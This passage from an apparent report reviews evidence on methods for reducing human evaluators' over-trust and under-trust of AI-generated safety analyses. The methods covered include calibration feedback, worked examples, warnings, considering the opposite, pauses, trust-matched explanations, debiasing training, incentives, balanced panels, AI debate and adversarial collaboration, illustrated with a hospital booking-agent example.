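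Successful training has usually combined expert instruction with a summary of the person's own errors, an approach that goes back at least to Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980). Mellers and colleagues (2014) combined scored probabilities with training in a large tournament for forecasting world events. Their training, too, taught people to reason about probability, so its results can't be attributed to feedback alone.

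*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested a cheaper method on 300 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. For the first 100 pictures, they saw the correct answer after each judgement. For the next 100, they instead saw the prediction of an AI system that they knew was about 94 percent accurate. They then judged 180 pictures with no help.

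The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three displays. The first showed only "blast" or "non-blast". The second showed well-calibrated probabilities, which were below 10 or above 90 percent for most pictures because the system was so accurate. The third showed the system's original probabilities, which were too close to 50 percent given its accuracy.

Only the overcautious display improved people's calibration. Among those who saw it, calibration error, measured as in the Brier example, fell from 0.063 in the first stage to 0.041 in the last, roughly equivalent to going from 25 points off to 20. The error hardly changed in the other two groups, although they too had seen 100 correct answers and four reports on how well they were scoring. That supports the doubts about simple feedback. But the experiment had no group that saw no answers, so it can't show what effect the answers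 had.

The proposed explanation is that people picked up the AI's general level of certainty. At the start, almost half of their answers were 10 percent or less, or 90 percent or more, far more certain than their accuracy of about 70 percent justified. The cautious AI showed them a more suitable level of doubt, while the well-calibrated AI was as certain as they were, but its accuracy justified that certainty. People didn't learn which cells deserved more doubt. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 points in every group, and the group with the cautious AI did not clearly get better than the others at telling blasts from other cells.

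In the earlier example, a general lesson in caution would improve both Ruth's and Daniel's scores. If each moved halfway towards 50 percent, Ruth would say 70 percent and score 0.25, and Daniel would say 40 percent and score 0.28. But neither would be better at finding a flawed analysis, and their estimates would still be 30 points apart. The same lesson would worsen the scores of an expert who was 95 percent confident and right 95 percent of the time. An organiser should therefore check that evaluators are overconfident before teaching them to be less certain. The organiser should also tell them if an AI display understates the AI's confidence.

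The study tested people right after training, on the same kind of picture, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would last or carry over to judging written analyses.

### Learning from worked examples

Showing evaluators where the flaw is may teach them more than giving a verdict alone. The closest evidence comes from *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading lung scans.

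After a lecture, the trainees watched a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. For half of the 336 trainees in the first experiment, the workshop included an AI system's analysis of each case, with an outline around the suspicious area, the probability of cancer and seven measurements such as size and density. The trainees then diagnosed 30 new scans with or without the AI. Fifteen of the scans showed cancer. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses from surgery or three years of follow-up.

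Among trainees who diagnosed without the AI, those who had seen it in the workshop were right 71.0 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for the others. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 10.2 points for those who had seen the AI and 13.6 points for the others. The gains were modest, but they came from less than half an hour of training and persisted without the AI.

Among trainees who had the AI's help with the 30 scans, those who had seen it in the workshop also rejected its correct advice less often, 15.5 percent of the time compared with 22.8 percent for those who hadn't. Both groups rejected its wrong advice about two-thirds of the time. Seeing the AI in the workshop therefore reduced under-reliance without increasing over-reliance.

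He and colleagues also report that the workshop made trainees better at overriding wrong advice (81.2 against 70.5 percent), but this result depends on an odd definition of "wrong". For that analysis, they counted the AI's answer as "benign" whenever it gave less than a 95 percent chance of cancer. The number of judgements they report implies that this made the AI wrong on 13 scans instead of 5. At least eight of the 13 must have been cancers to which the AI gave a chance of between 50 and 95 percent. A trainee who saw "80 percent" on one of these scans and diagnosed cancer would count as overriding the AI, though most people would call that following it.

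The researchers think the trainees learned what to look for by seeing examples of a scan's features beside a prediction. In the second experiment, 80 trainees had the AI's full help with the first 15 scans and none with the last 15. On the last 15, they were more accurate (87.7 percent versus 77.8 percent) and better calibrated than a group that never had help. Another group saw only the location of the suspicious area and the probability of cancer during the workshop. Their accuracy improved to 82.4 percent, but their calibration didn't.

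This fits the idea that explanations help people judge how sure to be, though no single comparison in the study isolates that effect. An evaluator learning to check safety analyses could similarly study ten old analyses in which a specialist has marked the flaw and written a probability beside it. However, the AI in this study was right on 25 of the 30 scans, and examples from a less accurate guide could teach trainees its mistakes.

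### When nobody knows the answer

Feedback on accuracy requires knowing the right answer, and for many AI-generated analyses the answer is unavailable or won't be known soon. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on advice often comes late, and that a bad result can have many causes besides the advice. People may never find out whether an analysis of a political question was right.

An organiser can plant analyses with known answers among the real ones. Evaluators then get immediate feedback, and the planted analyses can include dangerous flaws that rarely occur. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than a real one, and evaluators may learn to recognise the style of the person who writes them. Planted analyses also shouldn't carry real developers' names, because the organiser would be inventing those companies' records. This makes them better for teaching evaluators to find flaws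 than for teaching them which developers to trust. The organiser has to remove the planted analyses before anyone acts on the verdicts.

Another substitute is to turn an analysis into a forecast. The booking agent's analysis might imply that staff will correct fewer than five in every thousand changes during the first three months. Ruth and Daniel can each estimate the probability of that and get a Brier score in the spring. Forecasts test real analyses from real developers, but a good result doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. The agent could meet the target just because nobody attacked it.

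Forecasts also correct undue trust better than undue distrust. Suppose six of ten analyses are sound. Ruth approves nine, and the hospital soon discovers that three of them were flawed. Daniel approves two, both sound, and rejects eight, four of which are also sound. The hospital never connects the systems he rejected, so he never hears about his mistakes and may think his record is perfect. To avoid this, the hospital should pick some rejected systems at random and try them on made-up patient records.

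Outside testers can supply answers by repeating a developer's evaluation. This is the best way to build a record from which Daniel could estimate m. The checks on Anthropic's claims about Mythos produced useful figures in only weeks. However, outsiders tend to repeat famous tests and ignore dull ones, and a developer may collect only a handful of such results before it replaces the model.

Outside testers and expert panels also make mistakes, so evaluators learn less from their feedback. Suppose a panel correctly judges 80 percent of sound analyses and 80 percent of flawed ones. If 90 percent of one developer's analyses are sound and 60 percent of another's are, the panel will pass 74 percent of the first developer's analyses and 56 percent of the second's, a difference of 18 points instead of the real 30.

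Imperfect feedback may be particularly bad at exposing a slanted source. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked people whether a blue or a green policy was better on an imaginary planet. In each round, five experts from a news station each backed one policy. Some stations were helpful, some random, some reliably wrong and one slanted. Each expert at the slanted station backed blue 90 percent of the time when blue was better and 50 percent of the time when green was better. This resembles a developer that reports "safe" for nearly all its safe systems and half of its unsafe ones.

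In the first experiment, 123 Americans saw the correct answer after every round. After 28 rounds with each station, they had learned to rely on the helpful one, largely ignore the random one and reverse the advice of the reliably wrong one. They also learned to discount the slanted one, but not enough. When three of its five experts backed blue, people thought the two policies were about equally likely to be better, although blue had only a 19 percent chance. When the researchers replaced the correct answers with less reliable feedback, people struggled to detect the slant.

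Colleagues' opinions can help where no better answer exists. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, people who exchanged probabilities with their peers judged news stories more accurately than people who exchanged yes-or-no verdicts, and their judgements differed less by political party. But an organiser shouldn't score evaluators on agreement with colleagues, because a team that shares a dislike of one developer would score very well.

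A hospital that receives only a dozen analyses a year will need planted ones for most of its evaluators' practice. It could get better records of the developers by pooling its results with those of other hospitals, as long as every hospital includes the systems it rejected.

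## Using debiasing exercises, prompts and incentives

Feedback training requires analyses with known answers, and a hospital may have few of them. Other methods try to change how Ruth and Daniel think as they read. The simplest is one line of printed text. Others take a few minutes per analysis, an hour or more of training, or a permanent budget for bonuses.

### Warnings and disclaimers

OpenAI displays a notice to users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should consider checking important information. The evaluator only has to read it. Such a notice is meant to reduce undue trust, and ideally it would help Ruth catch more flawed analyses without making her reject sound ones more often.

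Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a similar notice in *AI talking science*. In October 2023, they showed 508 German adults a conversation in which an invented chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. About half of the participants first read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot (p = 0.11) or how credible they found its information (p = 0.15), and both differences were under 0.15 standard deviations. People's existing attitude to chatbots was much more strongly related to their ratings, nearly eight times as strongly for trustworthiness.

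Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55 percent failed a question about whether they had seen it. But the result was much the same without them. Greussing and colleagues suspect that the disclaimer was too general.

The experiment can't show whether a disclaimer helps people catch mistakes, because everything the chatbot told them was correct. If the disclaimer had lowered their trust, it would have made them doubt good information. A little evidence comes from people who received flawed advice. In their first event-planning experiment, Colombatto and colleagues twice reminded all 200 participants that AI systems can make mistakes. Those who asked for the AI's plan still tended to miss the step that the researchers had removed from it. Since everybody saw the reminders, they might have done even worse without them.

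Accurately labelling posts as AI-generated can also make people worse at telling true posts from false ones. In the spring of 2024, 433 people in China rated the credibility of eight short health posts in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all of them, four from accurate articles and four from rumours that experts had debunked. For each person, a random selection of the posts carried a red notice that the content had been detected as AI-generated. The notice lowered credibility ratings for true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised them for false ones.

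One explanation is that people think of AI as objective about facts but poor at explaining them. A simpler possibility is that the notice made readers less sure of themselves. The researchers had picked false posts that people found hard to believe and true posts they found easy to believe, so greater uncertainty would have moved both ratings towards the middle. The study used only eight posts on two subjects, so the result needs repeating. It also differs from what Nahar and colleagues found in America, where an AI label barely affected ratings of sound or fallacious comments.

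The notice led people who disliked AI to mark down true posts more than other people did, but it also made false posts about food safety somewhat more believable to them. Dislike of AI therefore increased undue distrust without fully protecting people from undue trust.

A specific warning may work better than a general one. The organiser could print "none of the 400 requests imitated an attacker" at the top of the hospital's analysis, so that Ruth knows where to look. But a specific warning can put people off a sound argument, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about ChatGPT's politics seem to have done. The organiser should therefore print only warnings that evaluators can check in the analysis itself.

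### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two instructions for reducing the bias found in the capital punishment experiment. One told people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The other told them to ask themselves how they would have judged the same study if it had come out the other way.

Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 people in total, one on how people take in evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, telling people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair.

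Asking for fairness did less because Ruth already thinks she is being fair, so the instruction gives her no reason to change what she is doing and doesn't help her find an error she can't see. The question about the opposite result gives her something specific to do, and her answer may surprise her. If Kunda is right that the bias comes from a one-sided search of memory, imagining the opposite conclusion should start a different search, which may turn up objections the first one missed.

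The method also works with experts and numerical estimates. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a figure they have just seen. The figure influenced experts less when they listed arguments against it. AI-generated analyses often supply such a figure. If the hospital's analysis reports that the agent handled 99.5 percent of requests correctly, Ruth could list reasons why the rate might be lower with real patients. Daniel already thinks the true rate is far lower, so Ruth's exercise would make his error worse. He should instead list reasons why the rate might be close to 99.5 percent.

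To reach bias about the source, the evaluator has to imagine a different developer instead of a different result. The exercise could go like this:

1. List the strengths and weaknesses of the analysis, and score each from 0 to 10 for how much it should affect the decision.
2. Imagine the same pages under the name of a developer you feel differently about, and score each item again.
3. Where the two scores differ, write down a fact about the developers that justifies the difference. If there isn't one, choose a single score for both.

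Suppose Daniel gives the missing hostile requests a 9, but admits that he would have given them a 5 if the analysis had come from a company he admires. Ruth gives them a 2, but would have given them an 8 if it had come from a company she dislikes. They should work out the right score by asking how likely somebody is to try to trick the booking agent, and what that person could do with the patient records. Neither of them can find it by averaging the two scores.

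Changing the developer has an advantage over changing the result, because people can have good reasons to treat opposite results differently. On the earlier figures for a test without hostile requests, a safe system passes 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one 60 percent. A safe system is therefore only 1.5 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass, while an unsafe system is 4 times as likely as a safe one to fail. Daniel could give little weight to a pass and a lot to a failure without being biased. But the test is equally easy whichever company's system wrote up the results.

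The version with developers seems to be untested. One weakness is that evaluators have to guess how they would have reacted, and those who see the point of the exercise may just write the same number twice. The exercise takes only a few minutes, though, and evaluators could do it just after the reveal in a blinded test. Ruth may not keep asking herself the question once it is no longer on the form.

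### Pauses and first answers

Evaluators can also accept advice because they have hardly thought about it. Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice, for instance by making them wait or give their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it could reduce over-reliance on AI.

*Adjust for Trust* tested whether pauses work better when they depend on how much the person trusts the AI. Participants solved 30 problems each. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. For every problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

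Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

In the experiment on pauses, which used only the science questions, people whose trust was above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's advice before they could answer. They relied on wrong advice less and made more accurate decisions. People whose trust was below 5 saw a message for ten seconds, before seeing the advice, saying that the AI was thinking. This didn't help, and the message was untrue because the AI was doing no extra thinking.

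A pause may help Ruth more than Daniel because it gives her time to notice a flaw, while Daniel has already stopped paying attention. But the two pauses also came at different points. Daniel might benefit from ten seconds with the advice in front of him, which the experiment didn't test.

One drawback of asking people to answer first is that they may become attached to their answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in a trivia tournament. On some questions, teams agreed on an answer, saw answers and explanations from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Teams generally used the advice well. They missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI answer, and wrong AI answers misled them 1.7 percent of the time. But when a team's first answer was wrong and one AI system agreed with it, the share of missed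 opportunities rose to 64.5 percent. Strong teams were especially prone to this.

No team in the tournament saw the AI answers straight away, so the tournament can't show that committing to an answer made people stubborn. They might have believed two matching answers over a third even without committing first. The result is still a reason for caution at any hospital that collects a verdict before showing evaluators more information. If Ruth has approved the booking agent and a second AI system then approves it too, she should check whether the second system tested anything that the first one left out. If it didn't, both approvals may share the same oversight.

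Practice looked more promising, with teams' error rate on these questions falling from 28 to 18 percent over the tournament.

### Explanations matched to trust

A pause adds no information, so it can't give Daniel a reason to reconsider. *Adjust for Trust* also tested explanations. The AI added a few sentences supporting its answer when someone's trust was below 5, and one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8.

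| Explanation | When people saw it | Effect on the targeted error | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the AI's answer | Trust below 5 | Under-reliance fell by 13 to 31 percent | Rose by 10 to 19 percent |
| Reasons against the AI's answer | Trust above 8 | Over-reliance fell by 10 to 23 percent | Rose by 8 to 20 percent |

The ranges cover the science questions and the medical diagnoses. The figures count only the problems on which the person and the AI disagreed at first and trust was at the relevant extreme. Both kinds of explanation also reduced the total of over-reliance and under-reliance, so neither simply replaced one error with the other. In the two settings where the researchers combined the two kinds of explanation, people did better than with either one alone.

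Showing the same explanation every time was less useful. Doctors who always saw reasons for the AI's diagnosis became less accurate overall. These explanations supported whatever the AI had answered, including its mistakes. The researchers suspect that people who constantly see explanations also see many misleading ones and stop believing explanations in general.

In the first experiments, the researchers used a simulated AI whose accuracy they controlled. They then repeated the test on science questions with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. Explanations reduced under-reliance from 65.1 to 44.4 percent when trust was low, and over-reliance from 56.4 to 42.4 percent when trust was high.

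These are some of the most promising results for correcting both errors, but they come from small groups, with 30 people per condition for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses. The conditions are also hard to compare. The researchers assigned people to them at random, but people's trust then rose and fell with what they saw, so the low-trust moments in one condition may have involved different kinds of people from those in another. Anyone who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so some of its benefit could have come from the wait.

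The kind of trust also matters. Participants learned the answer to every problem and then rated how helpful the AI had been, whereas Daniel dislikes a developer for reasons that may have nothing to do with how well its systems work. He may dismiss an explanation from the same system for the same reasons. A specialist with no link to the developer could write the explanation instead. It should point to the evidence, since Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12 percent more often.

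A hospital would also have to find out how much each evaluator trusts the system. The researchers tried to predict people's trust from their behaviour and did poorly, so it is better to ask people directly. The organiser could ask for a rating from 0 to 10 before each analysis, then give Ruth the best case against it and Daniel the best case for it.

This gives the organiser a lot of power. Someone who wants the booking agent approved could give every doubter a persuasive defence and withhold the criticism from admirers. To prevent this, the organiser should write both cases before seeing anyone's ratings, tell evaluators how the system works, and let them read the other case after they record a verdict. Giving everyone both cases from the start would be simpler and more open, but the experiments didn't test that option, so it isn't clear whether it would work as well.

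### Training people to recognise bias

Evaluators have to repeat exercises and pauses for every analysis. One-time training would be more convenient if its benefit carried into later work, but for decades the evidence for this was discouraging, because people often failed to apply what they had learned to unfamiliar problems.

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (*Debiasing Decisions*, 2015) got better results with a video of about 30 minutes and a computer game of about 60. The video defined three biases, gave examples and suggested ways to avoid them. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tended to bring out the same biases. After each level, they learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on new problems.

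Each of the two experiments had its own video and game. The first covered confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks), the fundamental attribution error, and the bias blind spot (thinking one is less biased than other people). The second covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance to a typical case, and assuming that other people think as one does. Across both experiments, 481 people completed the training, and 388 took a follow-up test two or three months later.

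| Training | Fall in bias straight afterwards | Fall in bias at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% after two months |
| First video | 19% | 20% after two months |
| Second game | 32% | 24% after three months |
| Second video | 26% | 19% after three months |

Much of the improvement lasted, though some biases returned faster than others. The first game's effect on confirmation bias fell from 1.09 standard deviations to 0.58 in two months. Players also improved on three forms of confirmation bias that the game hadn't taught, which suggests they had learned more than the answers to particular puzzles.

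People who watched the videos became better at naming and distinguishing the biases than people who played the games, at least at first. But in the first experiment, the game reduced bias more than twice as much as the video did. Daniel may be able to define confirmation bias after a lunchtime talk and still be prone to it.

Everyone in these experiments received some training, so part of the improvement could have come from taking similar tests more than once. That can't explain why people improved so much more after the first game than after the first video, since the researchers assigned them to one or the other at random. The tests were also questionnaires, and people knew that somebody was studying their decisions.

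In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tried the first game on graduate business students at HEC Paris, who didn't know they would be tested on it. In one of their ordinary classes, the students had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and nothing connected it with the game. At first glance the data gave no clear reason to withdraw, but comparing two graphs showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

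Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8 percent chose to race, compared with 72.2 percent of the 108 who hadn't, a difference of 13 percentage points with a margin of error of about 11. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 29 percent, but these shares imply a relative reduction of about 19 percent.

The students had chosen their own dates for the training, so those who went early might have been better decision-makers anyway. They did score somewhat higher on a test of reflective thinking, but the effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this and for grades. The effect was also at least as large among students who had trained within a few days before or after the case, who were probably more alike.

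The evidence that the benefit lasted is weaker. Of the students who had trained within the previous 11 days, 56.8 percent chose to race, compared with 63.2 percent of the 57 who had trained 43 to 52 days earlier. The difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance, but so could the difference between the students who trained earlier and those who had not trained at all.

Racing was also the wrong choice for every student, so a student who had only become more cautious would have looked less biased. In the same way, a stricter evaluator looks better in a test that contains only flawed analyses. The students' written reasons are some evidence against this explanation, because they suggest that trained students searched for support in a less one-sided way. A second case in which racing was the right choice would have been a better check.

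The training covered six biases. None was loyalty or hostility to a source, but two are similar. Training on the fundamental attribution error might help Daniel remember the insurers when he reads a developer's liability notice as proof of greed. Training on confirmation bias might help Ruth look for the test that the analysis left out. But the exercises were about personalities, card puzzles and baking, and didn't involve loyalty to a company.

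One of the baking exercises would adapt well to evaluating AI-generated analyses. In it, a cook replaces three ingredients in a cake, including sugar with honey, and the cake turns out well. Players learn to test whether the honey made the difference by putting the sugar back and changing nothing else. A label-swap test likewise changes only the developer's name, so an organiser could build a training session around one and use the evaluators' own results as the personal feedback.

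### Paying for accuracy

A hospital could also pay evaluators for verdicts that prove correct. This should help when people know the right answer but don't give it, or could find it with a little effort. A loyal party supporter who knows that unemployment fell under the other side's president, but says it rose, may give the true answer if paid a dollar for it. Similarly, an evaluator who rejects an analysis to make a point about its developer may give an honest verdict if paid for being correct.

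Payment reduces bias much less when people believe their answers, which may be why it didn't remove the partisan bias in Zhang and Rand's experiment or in Thaler's.

Suppose Daniel sincerely sets m at 0.5, so that a favourable report takes him from even odds to a 61 percent chance that a model is safe. The company's record would support an m of 0.1 and a figure of 76 percent. The hospital offers him a bonus based on the Brier score, equal to $10 minus $10 times his squared error. By his own reckoning, he can expect $7.62 if he says 61 percent and $7.40 if he says 76 percent, so the better answer looks to him like a loss of about 22 cents. If both $10 amounts were $1,000, it would look like a loss of about $22, so a bigger bonus gives him more reason to keep his mistaken estimate.

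The bonus might still persuade him to look up the company's record, if the record is available and he thinks it could change his mind. But evaluators may not want to look. The Psychologist describes research led by Jeremy Frimer in which Americans and Canadians could earn more by reading an essay against their own view of same-sex marriage. Most gave up the extra money, and liberals were as reluctant as conservatives. The organiser should therefore require evaluators to read the record instead of offering a reward for it.

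The design of a bonus matters as much as its size. If the hospital pays $50 for every flaw that an evaluator catches and nothing for approving a sound analysis, evaluators can earn the most by rejecting everything. That would reward Daniel's error and punish Ruth's. A bonus based on the Brier score treats both errors the same way, but someone has to know the right answers, as with feedback training.

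Small or unlikely rewards probably do little. Participants in *Adjust for Trust* earned ten cents for each correct final answer and still made the errors described above. Colombatto and colleagues offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event, an average of five cents a plan with 200 participants. Neither experiment compared people who were paid for accuracy with people who weren't, so the money may have helped somewhat.

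Rewards and penalties can also backfire. Morewedge and colleagues describe Israeli nurseries that began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as the price of extra childcare. Evaluators who check safety analyses out of professional duty might start to treat careful reading as optional, especially if the bonus is small or the hospital later withdraws it. And if people don't know which way they are biased, trying harder can lead them to adjust their judgments in the wrong direction.

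### Matching the method to the error

A hospital should choose a method according to the error its evaluators make, which it can find out from a label-swap test.

| Method | Error it could reduce | Strength of evidence | Tested on AI outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Undue trust | Weak; no significant effect on trust in a chatbot that gave correct information | Yes |
| "AI-generated" notice | Undue trust | Poor; in one experiment it made true and false posts harder to tell apart | Yes |
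| Considering the opposite result | Both | Moderate; it worked better than asking people to be fair | No |
| Considering a different developer | Both | None yet | No |
| Pause after the advice | Undue trust | Limited; it helped in small groups | Yes |
| Answering before seeing the advice | Undue trust | Mixed; people may cling to a wrong first answer | Yes |
| Explanations matched to trust | Both | Promising, but from small groups | Yes |
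| Training in recognising bias | Both, if it carries over to sources | Moderate for the biases taught, with effects up to three months later; none for source loyalty | No |
| Payment for accuracy | Both, where people are careless or insincere | Weak against sincere mistakes | No direct test |

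## Using debate and panels with opposed views

Even if a hospital corrects its evaluators one at a time, a panel of them can still give a biased verdict, because people who share a loyalty also share the errors it causes. Suppose an analysis has a 60 percent chance of being sound, and ten evaluators who admire the developer each say 80 percent. Their average is also 80 percent, and adding a hundred more admirers wouldn't change it. Averaging only reduces errors that vary at random from person to person. If each estimate also had a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, averaging ten estimates would reduce that standard deviation to about 5 points.

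Replacing five of the admirers with critics who each say 40 percent makes the errors cancel, so the average is right. This works only if the errors on the two sides are equally large and equally common.

| Panel of ten | Error of each evaluator | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten admirers | +20 | +20 |
| Five admirers, five critics | +20 and −20 | 0 |
| Five admirers, five critics | +30 and −10 | +10 |
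| Seven admirers, three critics | +20 and −20 | +8 |

If admirers' errors average +30 and critics' average −10, an organiser could balance them by recruiting three critics for every admirer, but would first have to measure the errors on analyses with known answers. Without that measurement, an organiser who sets the ratio can largely determine the panel's verdict.

Averaging opposed judgments doesn't show whether an analysis is sound, even when the errors cancel. If Ruth always says 90 percent and Daniel always says 30, their average is 60 for sound and flawed analyses alike. To recognize the flawed analysis, somebody has to notice that the hostile requests are missing and persuade the others that this matters. Debate is one way to make that happen.

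### Two AI systems and one judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person, or a weaker AI system, decides which is right. They wanted people to be able to supervise systems that know more than they do, and hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 Americans and chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges had to decide whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The claims came from a set of 121 whose answers experts had checked against scientific articles.

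Judges gave a verdict and their confidence, talked to the AI for three rounds, and then answered again. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In the comparison condition, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was right about half the time. In both conditions, judges could question the AI, and it could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

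| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before single adviser | Right after single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with a single adviser. Judges who heard one adviser therefore did worse than if they had always said 50 percent, while judges who heard a debate did slightly better.

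Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges benefited most from debate. Their accuracy was 15.2 points higher after a debate than after a single adviser, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics. But relative to their own first answers, both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The mainstream figure is larger because the single adviser made those judges less accurate. When a wrong adviser attacked a correct answer, mainstream judges kept the answer 39.5 percent of the time and sceptics 60.9 percent. The difference between the groups in how much debate helped could also be due to chance (p = 0.13).

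The single adviser was wrong half the time, and most people wouldn't keep consulting an adviser that unreliable. The published figures imply that judges ended up right about 84 percent of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37 percent when it didn't. If those rates held for better advisers, one that was right more than about 70 percent of the time would have led judges to the right answer more often than debate did. Debate is therefore most useful to a hospital that doesn't know how reliable its adviser is.

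The comparison between the two methods is also unfair. All 68 judges worked with the single adviser first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges also had practice by then. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate than before, which suggests that they didn't know much more about COVID-19, but thoughtful people may get more out of hearing two sides.

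Sceptics began only 2 points behind mainstream judges in the debates, so their beliefs had not greatly distorted their verdicts on these claims, and there was little bias for debate to remove. The same model argued both sides, so no one had a reason to favour one debater's developer either.

### Debates with newer models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. It covered ten subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as whether or not people have built supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two narrower statements, read a finished debate about them, and chose again. Each person judged one debate, and a separate group talked to a single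 adviser.

Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. Among the 80 who talked to a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

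This supports Rahman and colleagues' main finding, in a study that randomly assigned people to claims and used different judges in each condition. But the final accuracy of 57.6 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the judges may have done little better than chance. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

This time, people who began with a false general belief gained more, rising from 20.0 to 44.4 percent, while those who began with a true one rose from 61.7 to 70.2 percent. Neither gain was statistically significant by itself, and the first group had more room to improve. Someone who loathes a company may be harder to persuade than these participants were, because few people have much invested in whether a black hole can be photographed.

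Debate was less reliable with model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 percent, though this may only show that the model followed its instructions.

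Rahman and colleagues found the opposite for AI judges. Their judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, and those told to imitate the human participants reached 78.5 percent accuracy, higher than the humans. One likely reason for the conflict is that Carro and colleagues' model judges probably knew most of the facts from their training, so they could learn little from a debate. Carro and colleagues also report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at classifying answers, and that in several earlier successes the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see.

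In the hospital's case, Ruth and Daniel can read the whole two-page analysis, so two AI systems arguing over those pages might add little. The debate would be more useful if the debaters could also search the full record of the 400 requests and quote from it.

### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Debate leaves the decision to a judge, whereas in adversarial collaboration the opponents agree in advance on a test and on what each possible result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered the method out of frustration with researchers who talked past each other and cited only the findings that suited them. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists four steps: find the exact point of disagreement, agree on evidence that would resolve it, gather the evidence together, and publish the result jointly, whoever turns out to be right.

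Ruth and Daniel could do this in a week. They would ask a colleague they both respect to write 100 requests that try to trick the booking agent. Before anyone sends the requests, they would agree to reject the agent if three or more tricks succeed, to approve it with staff checking every change if none do, and to test another 200 requests if one or two do.

They should also write down how much each result would change their estimates, and check that the numbers are consistent. Suppose Daniel gives the connection a 30 percent chance of being safe, and says he would go up to 70 percent if no trick worked and down to 10 percent if any did. These numbers are consistent only if he sees a one in three chance that no trick will work, because 1/3 × 70 + 2/3 × 10 = 30. If he thinks the chance is much lower, he has to change one of his numbers, and it is better to discover this before the test.

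The method can bring opponents closer to agreement when a decisive test exists. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues worked with two camps of psychologists who disagreed about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display by more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. Language models sorted the competing claims and suggested experiments, which the researchers refined and ran. People did overestimate by more in that case, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. Since no other group tried to settle the dispute without AI, the result doesn't show how much the language models contributed.

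### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

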